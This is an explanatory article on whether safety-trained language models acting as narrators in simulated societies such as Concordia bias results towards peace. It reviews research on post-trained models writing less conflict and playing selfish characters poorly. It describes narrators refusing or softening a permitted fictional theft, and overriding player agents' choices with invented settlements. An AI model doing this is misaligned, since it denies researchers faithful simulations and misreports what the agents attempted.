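# Bias towards peace and cooperation in safety-trained narrators of simulated societies

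## What does the narrator of a simulated society do, and how could it favour peace?

Agent-based models are computer simulations in which many simulated individuals act in a shared environment. Researchers use them to study, for example, whether prices settle, whether a rumour spreads, or whether neighbours look after a common pasture or ruin it. For decades the individuals followed short hand-written rules. Now a large language model, a program that produces text by predicting what comes next, can play each individual. The model receives a description of the situation in plain English and outputs what the character tries to do. These simulated people or groups are called player agents.

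A simulation also has to determine what happens when characters act, such as whether a locked door opens when a character tries it and who hears the noise. In many simulations a language model decides this too, sometimes the same model that plays the characters, but with a different prompt. In that role the model is the narrator, or game master.

Developers train most widely used models to avoid harmful output, and models trained this way may not be neutral narrators. They might tone down violence, reconcile enemies without cause or decline to describe a betrayal, which would make the simulated society look more cooperative than its members are. No known experiment changes only the narrator's safety training and then measures cooperation, so the case for such a bias has to rest on how narration works and on related evidence, such as how much conflict these models write into fiction.

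### One turn in Concordia

Concordia is an open-source library from Google DeepMind for building simulations of this kind. Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues introduced it in *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* (2023). They took the term "game master" from tabletop role-playing games such as Dungeons & Dragons, where one person describes the world and the others say what their characters do. Observations, actions and events in Concordia are all English text.

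A turn begins when the narrator sends a player agent an observation of where the character is, what is going on and who else is there. The agent's software stores this in a memory and then queries its language model. In one common design, the queries follow three questions from the social scientists March and Olsen: what kind of situation is this, what kind of person am I, and what does a person like me do in a situation like this? The answer to the last question is the attempt, which states only an intention.

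To resolve the attempt, the narrator's model reads it together with a summary of the state of the world, works through some intermediate reasoning, and writes an event statement that fixes what happened. In one of the paper's examples, Bob tries to call Alice, and the event statement records that Bob called and Alice did not respond. Even in this simple case, the narrator has decided what Alice did without any input from her.

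Designers can declare quantities such as money, votes or goods to be "grounded variables", which the software tracks from turn to turn. The narrator then determines how the event changes these variables, and can reject an attempt that breaks the rules, such as a payment larger than the character's savings. The event also enters the narrator's memory, where it shapes later resolutions. Finally, the narrator judges which characters perceived the event, and the others receive no observation.

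The details vary between simulations. In *Doing Things with Words* (2025), a study of theory of mind in language-model agents, the agents pick their actions from a multiple-choice list, and a separate component of the simulation determines whether and how each action affects other agents. The fixed list limits what an agent can attempt, but it does much less to limit how the narrator decides the effects. Concordia has also changed. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Google DeepMind releases Concordia library v2.0*, clocks are now optional and an "engine" structures the exchange between agents and game master. The basic loop of observation, attempt, resolution and new observation remains.

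### How a narrator's habits become laws

Game theorists and computer scientists have a name for the part of a model that turns actions into consequences: the transition function. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, define it for environments like these as

p : S × A → Δ(S × O)

Here S is the set of possible states of the world, A is the set of joint actions (one action from every player), and O is the set of joint observations. The symbol Δ means "a probability distribution over". The function takes the current state and every player's action, and returns the probability of each new state together with what each player then sees. The rulebook and dice fill this role in a board game, and equations fill it in a physics simulation.

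In Concordia the narrator fills most of it. Vezhnevets and colleagues write the resolution step as

eₜ ~ p(· | f(zₜ), aₜ)

where aₜ is the attempt, zₜ the narrator's current picture of the world, f a function that formats that picture as a prompt, and eₜ the event. In this second formula p is the language model itself. (The narrator usually takes the agents one after another, in random order, so the joint action reaches it in pieces.) Whatever the model finds likely as a continuation of the text is, for the characters, what tends to happen. Suppose the model seldom continues "she creeps towards the granary" with a successful theft. Then theft seldom succeeds in that world, much as water there might seldom boil, and no character can do anything about it.

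A gentle narrator can also make the characters gentler over successive turns, without changing the instructions that define them. Concordia agents adapt through their memories while their model's weights stay fixed. If an agent tries to rob a neighbour and the narrator reports that it changed its mind, the agent remembers changing its mind. The model then draws on that memory when it is next prompted to describe what kind of person the character is.

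The designer decides how much freedom the narrator has. *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine* (Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues, 2025) describes a range from letting the model invent freely to holding it close to hard-coded rules. If ordinary code decides by a dice roll whether a theft succeeds and then subtracts the grain, the model can affect only how the theft is described. If the model decides the outcome in prose instead, its biases can affect whether the theft succeeds.

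### Base models, post-training and safety training

A language model starts out as a base model, which its developer trains on a very large body of text to predict the next piece of text. A base model given a passage about a burglary will continue it roughly as the passage suggests, whether it reads like a crime novel, a police report or a sermon.

Post-training is everything a developer does after pretraining to turn a base model into an assistant. The model learns to imitate example answers, then to produce answers that people or other models prefer. It often also goes through reinforcement learning, which trains it to produce outputs that score higher. Safety training is the part of post-training meant to make the model avoid harmful output, such as abuse aimed at a user or instructions for violence. Few studies separate its effects from those of the rest of post-training. If a model writes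 a mild quarrel where a base model would write a stabbing, the cause may be safety training, raters who liked pleasant prose, or example answers that were all polite.

These distinctions bear on the original argument for Concordia. In their 2023 paper, Vezhnevets and colleagues argue that a system trained to predict the next word across internet-scale text has absorbed much of human culture and can therefore supply plausible behaviour. That describes a base model, but simulations often run on post-trained models. The 2024 Concordia Contest, for example, used an instruction-tuned version of Google's Gemma 2. Post-training may leave the model's knowledge of human conflict largely intact but change how readily it depicts conflict.

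The same paper explains how such a habit could work unseen. A routine can be written in a prompt, where anyone can read it, or stored in the network's weights, where it guides the output without being put into words. The paper gives the example of a person who avoids obscenity without being able to define it. A narrator could avoid cruelty in the same way. Its prompt might ask for strict realism, and someone inspecting the prompt would find nothing wrong.

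### A theft of grain, resolved four ways

In an invented example, two villages, Oxley and Marden, share a granary of 100 sacks. (One Concordia Contest scenario also has two villages, which must negotiate an alliance against raiders.) Ilse, a player agent from Oxley, says she will try to take ten sacks after midnight, hide them in her barn, and leave a Marden-made harness buckle by the granary door so that Marden gets the blame. Nobody is on guard, and the door has no lock.

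| Resolution | Event that the narrator writes | Sacks left | What Marden perceives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | Ilse hides ten sacks in her barn and leaves the buckle by the door. | 90 | Ten sacks are missing, and a Marden buckle lies by the door. |
| Softened | At the door Ilse loses her nerve. She takes one sack and keeps the buckle in her pocket. | 99 | Nothing. |
| Amicable settlement | On the path Ilse meets Marden's elder and admits that Oxley is hungry. The two agree on fairer shares. | 100 | A neighbour asked honestly for help. |
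| Refusal | The model declines to describe a theft and a false accusation, and suggests a scene about teamwork. | 100 | Nothing, or the text of the refusal. |

An event in which the theft fails can also be faithful. If the villages had posted a guard, for example, the guard catching Ilse would follow from the attempt and the state of the world. This makes softening hard to spot in a single turn, since thieves do sometimes lose their nerve. It becomes a problem when nearly all of them do so without any reason in the simulated world.

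The softened version and the settlement also take decisions away from the players. In the 2025 paper, Vezhnevets and colleagues assign to the game master all parts of the story "not directly determined by the voluntary actions of player characters". The narrator can therefore decide whether the door creaks, but whether Ilse confesses to the elder is up to her player agent, which had said it wanted to do the opposite. If Marden's elder is also a player agent, the narrator has made that character's decision too. Under this division of roles, a settlement nobody sought clearly exceeds the narrator's authority, however plausible it reads.

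A refusal seems the easiest failure for a person reading the log to notice, but software may miss it. An event statement is a string of English, so unless the designer has written a check, the text of a refusal can go into the narrator's memory like any other event. If the narrator refuses to describe a theft from the granary, the granary stays full and a count of thefts will not include it.

The next morning, the Marden agents have a reason to protest their innocence, accuse Oxley of a trick, or put a guard on the door only if the narrator resolved the event faithfully. After any of the other resolutions, their next attempts will probably be friendly, and sincerely so. Altering one event has changed what several agents try next, including agents whose own turns the narrator handled accurately.

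A narrator can also produce the same peaceful outcome less visibly. It can record the theft accurately in the log and subtract ten sacks from the count, but then decide that nobody in Marden noticed, so the theft never starts the quarrel it should have.

### Less conflict, more kindness, or nicer agents?

The example shows two biases. A conflict-averse bias leaves out, weakens or ends conflict that the agents' attempts imply. A prosocial bias adds help, trust or reconciliation that the attempts do not imply. Ilse's loss of nerve is only conflict-averse, because it reduces harm without creating a friendship. The settlement shows both biases, since it replaces the theft with a fairer bargain. The refusal removes the conflict, and its suggested scene about teamwork would add some warmth if later turns used it.

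Prosocial bias can also occur when there is no conflict for the narrator to remove. Suppose Ilse tries to sell two sacks at market for the usual price. The narrator would be inventing generosity if it had the buyer pay double out of sympathy.

Conflict-averse and prosocial narrators bias a simulation under different conditions. A conflict-averse narrator has no effect in a society whose members never attempt anything hostile, and its effect is largest in a society of schemers. A prosocial narrator can inflate trust in every market scene even when no one attempts anything hostile.

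Neither is the same as niceness in the player agents. If the model that plays Ilse has had safety training, Ilse may never think of stealing, and a perfectly faithful narrator will then produce a log of a peaceful night. Telling these cases apart requires comparing what the agents attempt with what the narrator says happens. A peaceful event suggests narrator bias only if it follows a hostile attempt, and even then the caveat about guards and lost nerve applies. Attempts are clean evidence of the agents' own inclinations only at the start, because from the second turn on the agents respond to a world the narrator has already described.

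Instructions can also make a simulated society peaceful, even without any effect from training. *Towards LLM-Agents That Play Dungeons & Dragons Using Iterative Prompting*, by Joshi, Ajmeri and O'Hara, describes a Concordia simulation of a fantasy campaign and includes the prompts. The game master is told to keep the game fun for the players and to re-orient the campaign if anyone strays far from the group's shared memories. A character who robbed the party would probably count as having strayed. The player agents are told to collaborate on the task at hand. These instructions suit a game among friends, but a harmonious transcript could result from either prompt or from the training of the model behind both.

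Dizaji (2024), in *Incentives to Build Houses, Trade Houses, or Trade House Building Skills*, comes closer to a test of whether a game master's aims matter. Six characters in his Concordia simulation trade materials, houses and building skill under different systems of government, and the game master pursues either equality or productivity. The characters seemed to build more houses under the most centralised system when the goal was equality, and under the most libertarian one when it was productivity. However, the game master also set the taxes, so its goal worked through policy as well as narration, and Dizaji presents the work as exploratory. The result fits the idea that a narrator's priorities can shape a simulated economy, but it is not evidence about safety training.

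### Why the purpose of the simulation matters

Whether it is a defect for the narrator to soften a theft depends on what the simulation is for. Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) distinguish three purposes, adapting a typology that Ron Edwards devised for role-playing games. Evaluationists want to test and compare AI systems, Dramatists want a good story, and Simulationists want a model of how real societies work. The same software can serve all three groups, but no single scenario serves them equally well.

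Evaluation mainly requires a fair and repeatable test. A narrator that softens betrayals makes the test unfair even when every agent faces the same narrator, because it helps only the agents that attempt betrayal. The narrator quietly cancels a treacherous agent's worst moves, so that agent may look almost as cooperative as an honest one. The test also cannot measure how well an agent discourages antisocial behaviour if the narrator has already removed that behaviour.

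The narrator has more freedom in storytelling, where Vezhnevets and colleagues allow the Dramatist to put a satisfying narrative ahead of consistent procedure. An elder who turns up on the path at midnight may be what the scene needs. The narrator has no true outcome to misreport, but it can still make the story worse in a way that readers can see. The same paper describes a possible game master that sets up an antagonist and gives that character secret knowledge to raise the tension. A narrator that cannot let the antagonist do harm will do this badly.

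People who simulate societies to study them have the most to lose from this bias and the least chance of noticing it. Edwards describes what they want as "a little pocket universe without fudging", and a narrator is fudging when it makes a theft fail without any cause in the simulated world. This can make the overall picture too rosy, and it can also hide the effect of a particular measure. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a night watch protects the granary, and runs the simulation with and without one. If the narrator makes most thefts fail anyway, both runs will show little theft, and the watch will look like a waste of money. The 2023 Concordia paper treats a causal effect found inside the model as a prediction about the real world, so a researcher using that approach would wrongly predict that the watch does not work.

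Some users run simulations to produce training data for other AI systems. The 2025 paper treats this as an aim that can occur with any of the three purposes, since the data always has a further use. Softened stories could still be passable data for a model meant to write gentle fiction. Softened accounts of how villages quarrel over grain would be worse for a model meant to learn how people behave, because it would learn the narrator's version as part of what is normal.

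## Do safety-trained models write less conflict than people do, and why?

In fiction, post-trained models write less anger and hostility than the base models they came from. Only one family of models clearly writes less than people do, and the studies do not isolate safety training as the cause. Researchers can measure this by comparing what a model and a human author write from the same starting point. This is the closest evidence on how training affects narrators, which also continue a story someone else began when they decide the outcome of an attempt.

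### One model at four stages of training

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, took human short stories, cut each one off partway and had language models write the rest. They used OLMo, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, because the institute publishes intermediate versions as well as the finished model. The four versions in the study have the same size (32 billion parameters) and the same pretraining:

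- the base model;
- a version that has learned to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning);
- a version that has also learned from pairs of answers in which one counts as better (direct preference optimisation);
- the finished model, which has also gone through reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

The stories came from three collections. *The New Yorker* supplied 3,023, published between 1945 and 2019. Another 230 came from Tell Me A Story, for which 28 recruited writers wrote from set prompts in workshops, and 100 came from StoryStar, a website where anyone can post fiction. Li and colleagues cut each story after 40%, 60%, 80% and 90% of its sentences and sampled five continuations from every version at every cut. They compared these continuations with the rest of the author's text.

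A classifier, a much smaller language model, then gave each sentence one of 28 emotion labels. Li and colleagues count anger, annoyance, disapproval and disgust as conflict. For the *New Yorker* stories, the percentages of sentences were as follows.

| Emotion | Human authors | Base model | After imitation | After preference training | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 20.0 | 46.7 | 10.6 | 8.4 | 7.7 |
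| Surprise and curiosity | 21.0 | 32.5 | 26.0 | 13.6 | 13.0 |
| Fear and nervousness | 8.0 | 2.1 | 8.6 | 10.2 | 10.3 |
| Sadness and loss | 8.6 | 2.0 | 9.0 | 11.0 | 10.9 |
| Warmth | 6.4 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 5.6 |
| Neutral | 28.7 | 13.2 | 35.0 | 43.1 | 45.1 |

Human authors wrote conflict into one sentence in five, and the finished model into about one in thirteen. Neutral sentences made up most of the difference. Fear and sadness in the finished model's writing ended slightly above the human level, so the writing had not turned cheerful. In a snorkelling story that Li and colleagues give as an illustration, the human version has a bell call the swimmer back to the boat for lunch, while the finished model's version has a shadow slide along the seabed.

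Warmth, which covers labels such as caring, gratitude and love, changed little after the imitation stage and stayed below the human level throughout. If a narrator behaved the same way, it would be biased against conflict rather than towards prosocial behaviour. It would leave out the quarrel over the granary without adding a friendship between Oxley and Marden.

The combined share of conflict and surprise in the model's continuations is about half the human share at every cut. This holds even at the earliest cut, where the model had to write more than half the story, so tidy endings do not account for the drop.

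The finished model's output also varied much less with the text it was continuing. In the human texts, conflict and surprise together account for 41% of sentences in *The New Yorker* and 23% on StoryStar, a gap of nearly 18 percentage points. In the finished model's continuations, the widest gap between any two collections is about 3 points, even though the model was given at least 40% of each story and told to keep the same tone. For a narrator, this could matter as much as the low average, because it would describe a blood feud and a harvest festival in much the same tone.

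### The base model's 47%

Taken alone, the *New Yorker* figures suggest that a base model exaggerates conflict and that post-training overcorrects. Li and colleagues read them roughly that way, and suggest that web text over-represents emotionally charged genres.

The other two collections fit this explanation badly. On Tell Me A Story the base model wrote conflict into 12.2% of sentences, against 11.2% for the human authors. On StoryStar the figures were 9.7% and 9.9%. A general tilt towards anger from pretraining should have appeared there too. (The base model did write too much surprise and curiosity in all three collections, so it was no perfect mirror of human fiction.)

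The base model's *New Yorker* continuations also have unusually long sentences. They average about 500 words but only 12 sentences, or roughly 41 words a sentence, compared with 16 for the human authors. Li and colleagues sampled every version at a temperature of 1.2, which makes unlikely words more likely, and base models are prone to ramble at such settings. A classifier trained on ordinary literary sentences may not label rambling text reliably. The base model's sentences also ran long on the other two collections, but less so.

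The comparison with the finished model is more reliable on those two collections, although they are much smaller. There the finished model wrote conflict into 5.9% and 5.2% of sentences, about half the human share, while the base model came close to that share.

The base model and the tuned versions received different prompts, so the difference between the base model and the first tuned version may not be due to tuning alone. The base model received only the story so far, while the tuned versions received a chat message asking them to continue the story to its conclusion in the same style. To test the effect of this instruction, Li and colleagues gave it to the base model as plain text before the story. On *New Yorker* stories, the combined share of conflict and surprise fell from 79% to 69%, still far above the finished model's 21%. On the other two collections, it hardly changed.

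The wording of the request therefore explains only a small part of the drop. However, the control did not include the chat format, which marks who is speaking, and a tuned model may react to that format as well as to the words. Only the three tuned versions share exactly the same format. Among them, conflict on *New Yorker* stories falls from 10.6% to 7.7%, a modest change compared with the fall from 46.7%.

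### Qwen, Llama and Gemma

Li and colleagues repeated the comparison on three other families, with one base model and one tuned model from each. For these they report conflict and surprise only as a combined share. Each cell below gives that share for the base model and then the tuned model, with the human share in brackets. (The human figures vary because the sets of matching stories do.)

| Model family | *New Yorker* | Tell Me A Story | StoryStar |
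|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 32B | 79.2 → 20.7 (41.0) | 44.9 → 19.5 (26.5) | 33.4 → 17.3 (23.2) |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 67.6 → 38.9 (41.0) | 43.8 → 29.1 (25.4) | 30.0 → 28.6 (22.6) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.4 → 35.3 (37.2) | 58.4 → 55.9 (25.4) | 57.2 → 55.8 (22.6) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.1 → 32.8 (33.1) | 48.0 → 27.9 (25.4) | 46.9 → 24.9 (22.6) |

The tuned model has a lower share than its base model in every cell, so OLMo is not the only model in which tuning lowers it. However, tuned Qwen, Llama and Gemma are just under the human share on *New Yorker* stories and above it on the other collections. Tuning hardly changes Llama's share on the two smaller collections, where it stays at more than twice the human share.

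The claim that tuned models write less conflict than people therefore rests on the OLMo results. It may also hold for the other models, but the published figures don't show whether it does, because a combined figure could include less anger and more surprise. The models are also small or mid-sized, and Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 are at least two years old. A simulation today would probably use a newer model.

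### What an emotion label leaves out

An emotion label describes the feeling a sentence expresses, not who won, who lost or who forgave whom. In the faithful resolution of the grain theft, Ilse hides ten sacks in her barn and leaves the buckle by the door. A classifier would probably mark that sentence as neutral, although it reports a theft and the start of a false accusation. A scene in which the two villages shout at each other and then agree on fairer shares would score high on conflict. A model could therefore stop writing most of its angry sentences and still narrate every theft as successful.

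The classifier also makes many errors. Li and colleagues tested it on 1,000 sentences labelled by GPT-5.5. It found about half of the sentences labelled as conflict, and about two thirds of the sentences it marked as conflict had that label. They argue that these errors affect human and model text alike, so they can shrink a real difference but not create one.

That argument assumes the classifier errs equally often on both kinds of text, and there is some reason to doubt it. *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) compared human short stories with stories by five recent models. The models conveyed emotion mainly through bodily sensation in 81% of stories and mainly by naming the feeling in 8%. For human authors, the figures were 38% and 29%. A classifier will almost certainly recognise anger in "he was furious", but it might well label "his jaw tightened" as neutral. Some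 of the anger that seems to be missing from the models' text could therefore be there, expressed through physical description.

This is unlikely to be the whole explanation. A story can just as easily convey fear and sadness through tight chests and heavy limbs instead of naming them, yet the same classifier found more of both in the finished OLMo model's text than in the human text. Russell and colleagues also did not include OLMo in their comparison.

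### Endings and plots

Complaints that machine-written stories are placid predate these measurements. In *Experimental Narratives*, Beguš (2023) gave people and GPT models the same prompts about humans who make or love an artificial human. The generated stories began by plainly introducing the setting and characters, while the human stories, though often clumsy, tended to open with the problem, as in "Sam didn't know she wasn't human."

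In *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?*, Tian, Huang and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4's plots had fewer bad endings and less tension than human ones. One of the study's readers disliked a "miraculous turn" in a story where nearly everyone suffers a tragedy and the hero goes to jail, but the closing lines justify it all with an uplifting thought. Another described stories with so few obstacles that the hero's life was "a straight line upwards". Tian and colleagues mention training on human preferences only as a possible cause.

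The comparison by Russell and colleagues is much larger, and it is closer to a narrator's task because it examines how events turn out. They took 10,272 published short stories and used a Gemini model to infer a writing prompt from each. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 then wrote a story for every prompt. Gemini 3 Flash, one of the five story writers, also answered 304 fixed questions about each of the 61,608 stories, such as whether the hero's choices look morally clear or mixed. Its answers agreed well with those of two human annotators on a small sample.

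Several of the differences concern the way a conflict ends:

| Feature of the story | Human authors | Models |
|---|---|---|
| A character's understanding or acceptance resolves the main events | 27% | 47% |
| The protagonist's own choice brings about the resolution | 46% | 69% |
| The story presents the protagonist's choices as morally mixed | 59% | 38% |
| The narrator comments openly on the theme | 52% | 77% |
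| There are no subplots | 57% | 79% |

In the softened version of the grain theft, Ilse stops at the granary door because she has a change of heart, although nothing in the simulated world prevents the theft. A narrator with the habits of these story-writing models would resolve conflicts this way more often than human authors do, and it would read as good characterisation.

The models handle conflict differently. Claude's stories escalate least and favour quiet endings. GPT-5.4 uses gossip to drive its plots more than any other source and leaves reconciliations ambiguous. Gemini's stories have the tidiest endings but also the bleakest settings, 88% of them oppressive. They resemble the writing of the finished OLMo model, which stayed sad but lost its anger. A narrator can therefore settle every dispute even in a simulation with a grim atmosphere.

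These results don't show the effect of post-training, because Russell and colleagues included no base models in their comparison. All five models also worked from a short premise written by another post-trained model, so any softening in the premise would carry through to all of their stories. The human stories came from anthologies, whose editors presumably look for moral complexity, so the gap between the models and an average human storyteller may be smaller than the one measured.

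Two studies address the question less directly, by looking at what models choose to put in a story. In *Style over Story*, Jung, Choi and colleagues (2025) gave models a pool of 200 constraints on style, character, setting and events, and asked which they would use to plan a story. The models favoured style. When asked to be creative, they chose stranger settings, such as outer space, but not different events or characters. In a follow-up, *Narrative Landscape* (2026), the same group had six models choose 20 constraints at a time, over 2,880 runs. GPT-5 kept choosing the same ones and used only 113 of the 200 when told to aim for quality, while Qwen-Max used them all.

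Neither study measured conflict, but the follow-up did test how instructions affect a model's plans. When GPT-5 was told to write as a hopeful author or as a cynical one, its choices were about equally consistent and equally varied, but it chose very different constraints. An instruction can therefore change what a model plans to write about. This result doesn't show whether the model carries the darker plan through to the finished text, which requests to play a villain test more directly.

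### Four possible causes

The simplest suggestion is that models write gentle plots because they were trained on gentle books. *AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (2025), a study of stories by GPT-4o-mini, gives the hypothetical example of a model trained on self-published novels, Hallmark film scripts and advertisements for fjord cruises, which would probably follow their plots rather than that of the *Odyssey*. This may explain some of what models write, but it cannot explain the change in OLMo. The base model was trained on the same books as the finished one, and it wrote at least as much conflict as the human authors, or very nearly as much.

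That change must then come from post-training or from the chat format that comes with it. Li and colleagues suggest several possible causes without settling on one: raters who reward conventional prose, example answers in the style of routine tasks, reinforcement learning on checkable answers, and reward models that reflect broad tastes. They do not list harmlessness training, but their results do not rule it out.

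**Raters prefer familiar text.** Li and colleagues cite an argument by Zhang and colleagues (2025) that people who compare answers systematically favour the one that feels familiar, and that this narrows what models produce. This would explain why OLMo's continuations grew alike across three very different collections, but it explains less well why they contain so little conflict. If raters favoured text that resembles ordinary fiction, a model should end up at about 10% conflict, the human level on StoryStar. The finished OLMo model ended below that on all three collections. The explanation could still work if raters found the even tone of an assistant's answers familiar, rather than the tone of popular fiction.

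**A few stock stories dominate the preference data.** In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) asked four small current models for a story 20,000 times, with no further instructions. Of the resulting stories, 88% contained at least one word from a list of eleven. Half contained a lighthouse, and more than a quarter had a character called Elias. Characters were typically clockmakers, bakers or fishermen in an idyllic world before modern industry.

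They then searched OLMo 3's public training data for the same words. The words are rare in published novels and web text. Of the 78,958 stories in the post-training data, 3,053 (just under 4%) contain at least one. The share rises from 3.0% in the imitation data to 8.0% in the preference data and 10.9% in the reinforcement-learning data. A small number of examples, mostly late in training, seems to have had a very large effect.

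Much of the remaining post-training fiction is fan fiction, toilet humour or adult material. Hamilton and Mimno wonder whether alignment leads a model to prefer the "safest" examples, but they don't test this. One small hint in their data is that WildGuardMix, a collection made for safety work, has the highest share of stories with stock words. That share is 22.8%, but it represents only 23 of 101 stories.

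This work traces names and settings rather than conflict, and a story about a lighthouse keeper can still contain conflict. It also provides little evidence of what raters preferred, because Hamilton and Mimno counted only the winning answer in each pair. If the losing stories featured lighthouses just as often, the raters' choices did not contribute to the pattern.

**Harmlessness training may spread to fiction.** To make a model refuse to help with a stabbing, developers train it on requests where the right answer is a refusal or something milder than what was asked for. The model uses the same weights to write fiction, so a tendency to steer away from violence could carry over from advice to stories unless training teaches the model to treat the two differently.

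Part of the OLMo result fits this explanation. Anger and disgust fell well below the human level while fear and sadness did not, roughly as one would expect if training had discouraged hostility between people. But surprise and curiosity also fell, by half between the imitation stage and the end of training, though neither is harmful. Li and colleagues also measured how unevenly a story moves from topic to topic and found 22% less variation in the finished model than in the human texts. Avoiding harm would not have this effect, so at least some of the flattening must have a more general cause, which could also have reduced conflict.

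Outright refusal is the most recognisable product of safety training, but the five models in Russell and colleagues' study declined only 24 of more than 51,000 requests for stories. If harmlessness training affects ordinary fiction like this, it does so by making the content milder.

The timing of the drop in conflict does not single out one cause either. On StoryStar, conflict went from 9.7% to 8.4% at the imitation stage, which is within the margin of error, and then fell clearly to 5.8% with preference training. That pattern would fit either of the explanations that involve preferences. On Tell Me A Story, more than half of the drop came at the imitation stage, before the model had seen any preference pairs. Developers can also put safety examples into both stages, so timing alone would not show whether those examples caused the drop.

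### Experiments that could separate them

The OLMo base model and its post-training data are both public, so a group with enough computing power could run the most direct experiment. The group would train the base model twice, once on the full data and once with other examples replacing those that teach it to refuse or avoid harm, so that both versions get the same amount of training. Both would then continue the same stories in the same format. If harmlessness training reduces conflict, the second version should write more conflict than the first while surprise stays low. If nothing changes, the cause is something else.

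Researchers could test the effect of the stock stories the same way, by removing the 3,053 that Hamilton and Mimno identified and retraining. Elias would probably appear less often. If he did but conflict did not become more common, the repeated stories would explain why machine fiction is so uniform but not why it contains so little conflict.

Testing the preference for familiar text calls for human raters. They would compare pairs of continuations in which one ends in betrayal and the other in reconciliation. The researchers would match each pair for quality and for familiarity, which they could estimate from how probable a base model finds the text. If raters still chose reconciliation, they would be rewarding peace itself. If the preference vanished, familiarity would be the better explanation. Existing preference data could give a cheaper first answer, provided that researchers compared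 winning stories with losing ones. (*Utopian Illusion*, a paper about simulated societies, includes an analysis of preference datasets.)

Varying the kind of conflict would also help separate these explanations. A knife fight involves the sort of harm that safety training targets, while a feud between two chess players, or a sister contesting a will, involves almost none. Harmlessness training should therefore make knife fights rarer but leave the other two about as common. A general preference for calm or conventional prose should reduce all three.

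In each of these experiments, researchers should record what happens in the story as well as how angry the sentences sound. For example, they could give a model the scene with the granary, the unlocked door and Ilse's plan, then count how many sacks are left the next morning in the model's story.

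## Do these models soften or refuse betrayal and cruelty when a scene calls for them?

Post-trained models seldom refuse requests for fiction, but they play selfish and scheming characters less faithfully than kind ones. Sometimes they turn a subtle scheme into an open quarrel. Most of this evidence comes from models playing characters rather than narrating, and the largest test covers models from 2025 or earlier.

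In the story experiments, the models could largely choose how much conflict to write. A narrator has less choice, because the theft and the false accusation are already part of the attempt it must resolve. Role-play tests are closer to the narrator's situation, because their prompts explicitly describe a character as cruel or deceitful.

### Eight hundred characters at four moral levels

Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, built a test called Moral RolePlay from scenes in published fiction. They used a Gemini model to sort the characters into four moral levels, drew 200 characters from each level, and had 18 versions of current models play them.

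| Moral level | Kind of character | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Paragons | Virtuous and selfless, such as Jean Valjean in *Les Misérables* | 3.21 |
| Flawed but good | Well-meaning, with faults or questionable methods | 3.14 |
| Egoists | Put their own interests first, without necessarily wishing harm | 2.71 |
| Villains | Actively try to harm others, such as the cruel young king Joffrey Baratheon | 2.62 |

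Each model received a character profile, a description of the scene and an instruction to perform as an expert actor. Another language model then listed every point where the character's words, actions or thoughts clashed with the profile, and rated each lapse from 1 (minor) to 5 (severe). The score is

S = 5 − 0.5D − 0.1Dₘ + 0.15T

where D is the sum of the ratings, Dₘ the highest single rating, and T the number of turns the character speaks. The last term makes up for the fact that a longer dialogue offers more chances to slip. A character who speaks ten times and has two lapses, rated 5 and 3, scores 5 − 4 − 0.5 + 1.5 = 2.0.

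The mean falls at every step down the moral scale, but most of the drop comes between flawed-but-good characters and egoists, where it falls by 0.43, compared with 0.07 at the step before and 0.09 at the step after. At that step, Qwen3-Max's score fell by 0.65, Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 0.48 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 0.30. The pattern stayed the same when Yi and colleagues changed the prompt from "you are playing" the character to "you are" the character.

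A drop of 0.43 is consistent but small, and the models did not turn villains into good characters. One extra lapse of the mildest kind lowers the score by at least 0.5, so in dialogues of equal length an egoist averages less than one extra minor lapse compared with a flawed hero.

### Why selfish characters matter most

In studies of cooperation, defecting means taking a private gain at the group's expense. A farmer who grazes too many sheep on a common pasture usually means his neighbours no harm. He would count as an egoist in Moral RolePlay, or as flawed but good if his children were hungry. Ilse, who wants ten sacks of grain and would rather Marden took the blame, falls in the same range.

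The scores fall for the kind of character who usually defects. If models had trouble only with outright villains, the problem would matter little for most cooperation research, since few commons fail because people are sadistic.

However, the score counts any departure from the profile, so an egoist loses points for sharing his grain and also for burning down the granary for fun. A low score therefore shows that the models got the egoists wrong, but we have to read what they wrote to see whether they softened them.

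### Shouting in place of scheming

In one scene that Yi and colleagues describe in detail, Maeve, a manipulative queen, wants to enter the tower of Erawan, a secretive and paranoid king. In the original story, she changes shape and tries to seduce him. GLM-4.6, which had the best score for villains, wrote a tense exchange of hints and provocations. Claude Opus 4.1, with its reasoning mode on, had Maeve call Erawan an "arrogant fool" while he shoved her and threatened to send her back "in pieces".

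The scorer took 8 points off the GLM version and 16 off the Claude version. Claude's scene is more hostile than the original, but its characters are also more candid, which accounts for 9 of the 16 points. Maeve gives away where a key is, and Erawan reveals a family secret.

Yi and colleagues call this a common failure, and suggest that safety training penalises deceptive language more heavily than plain aggression. Their scores for individual traits support that explanation only weakly. Among villains, deceitful characters lost 3.54 points on average and cruel ones 3.33, but only 26 villains were labelled "deceitful", against 181 labelled "cruel", and most characters had several labels. The 154 manipulative villains lost 3.39, only slightly more than the cruel ones. Villains labelled "loyal" lost 3.74, more than the deceitful ones, though safety training is unlikely to discourage loyalty.

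The results for individual characters are just as mixed. Two of them fit the idea that aggression is easier to play than deceit. Francis Begbie, the impulsive brawler in *Trainspotting*, lost only 1.29 points, while Kate, the cold manipulator in *East of Eden*, lost 3.70. But John Beecham in *The Alienist*, whose profile lists violence, paranoia and cruelty but not deceit, lost the most of any villain, at 3.88 points.

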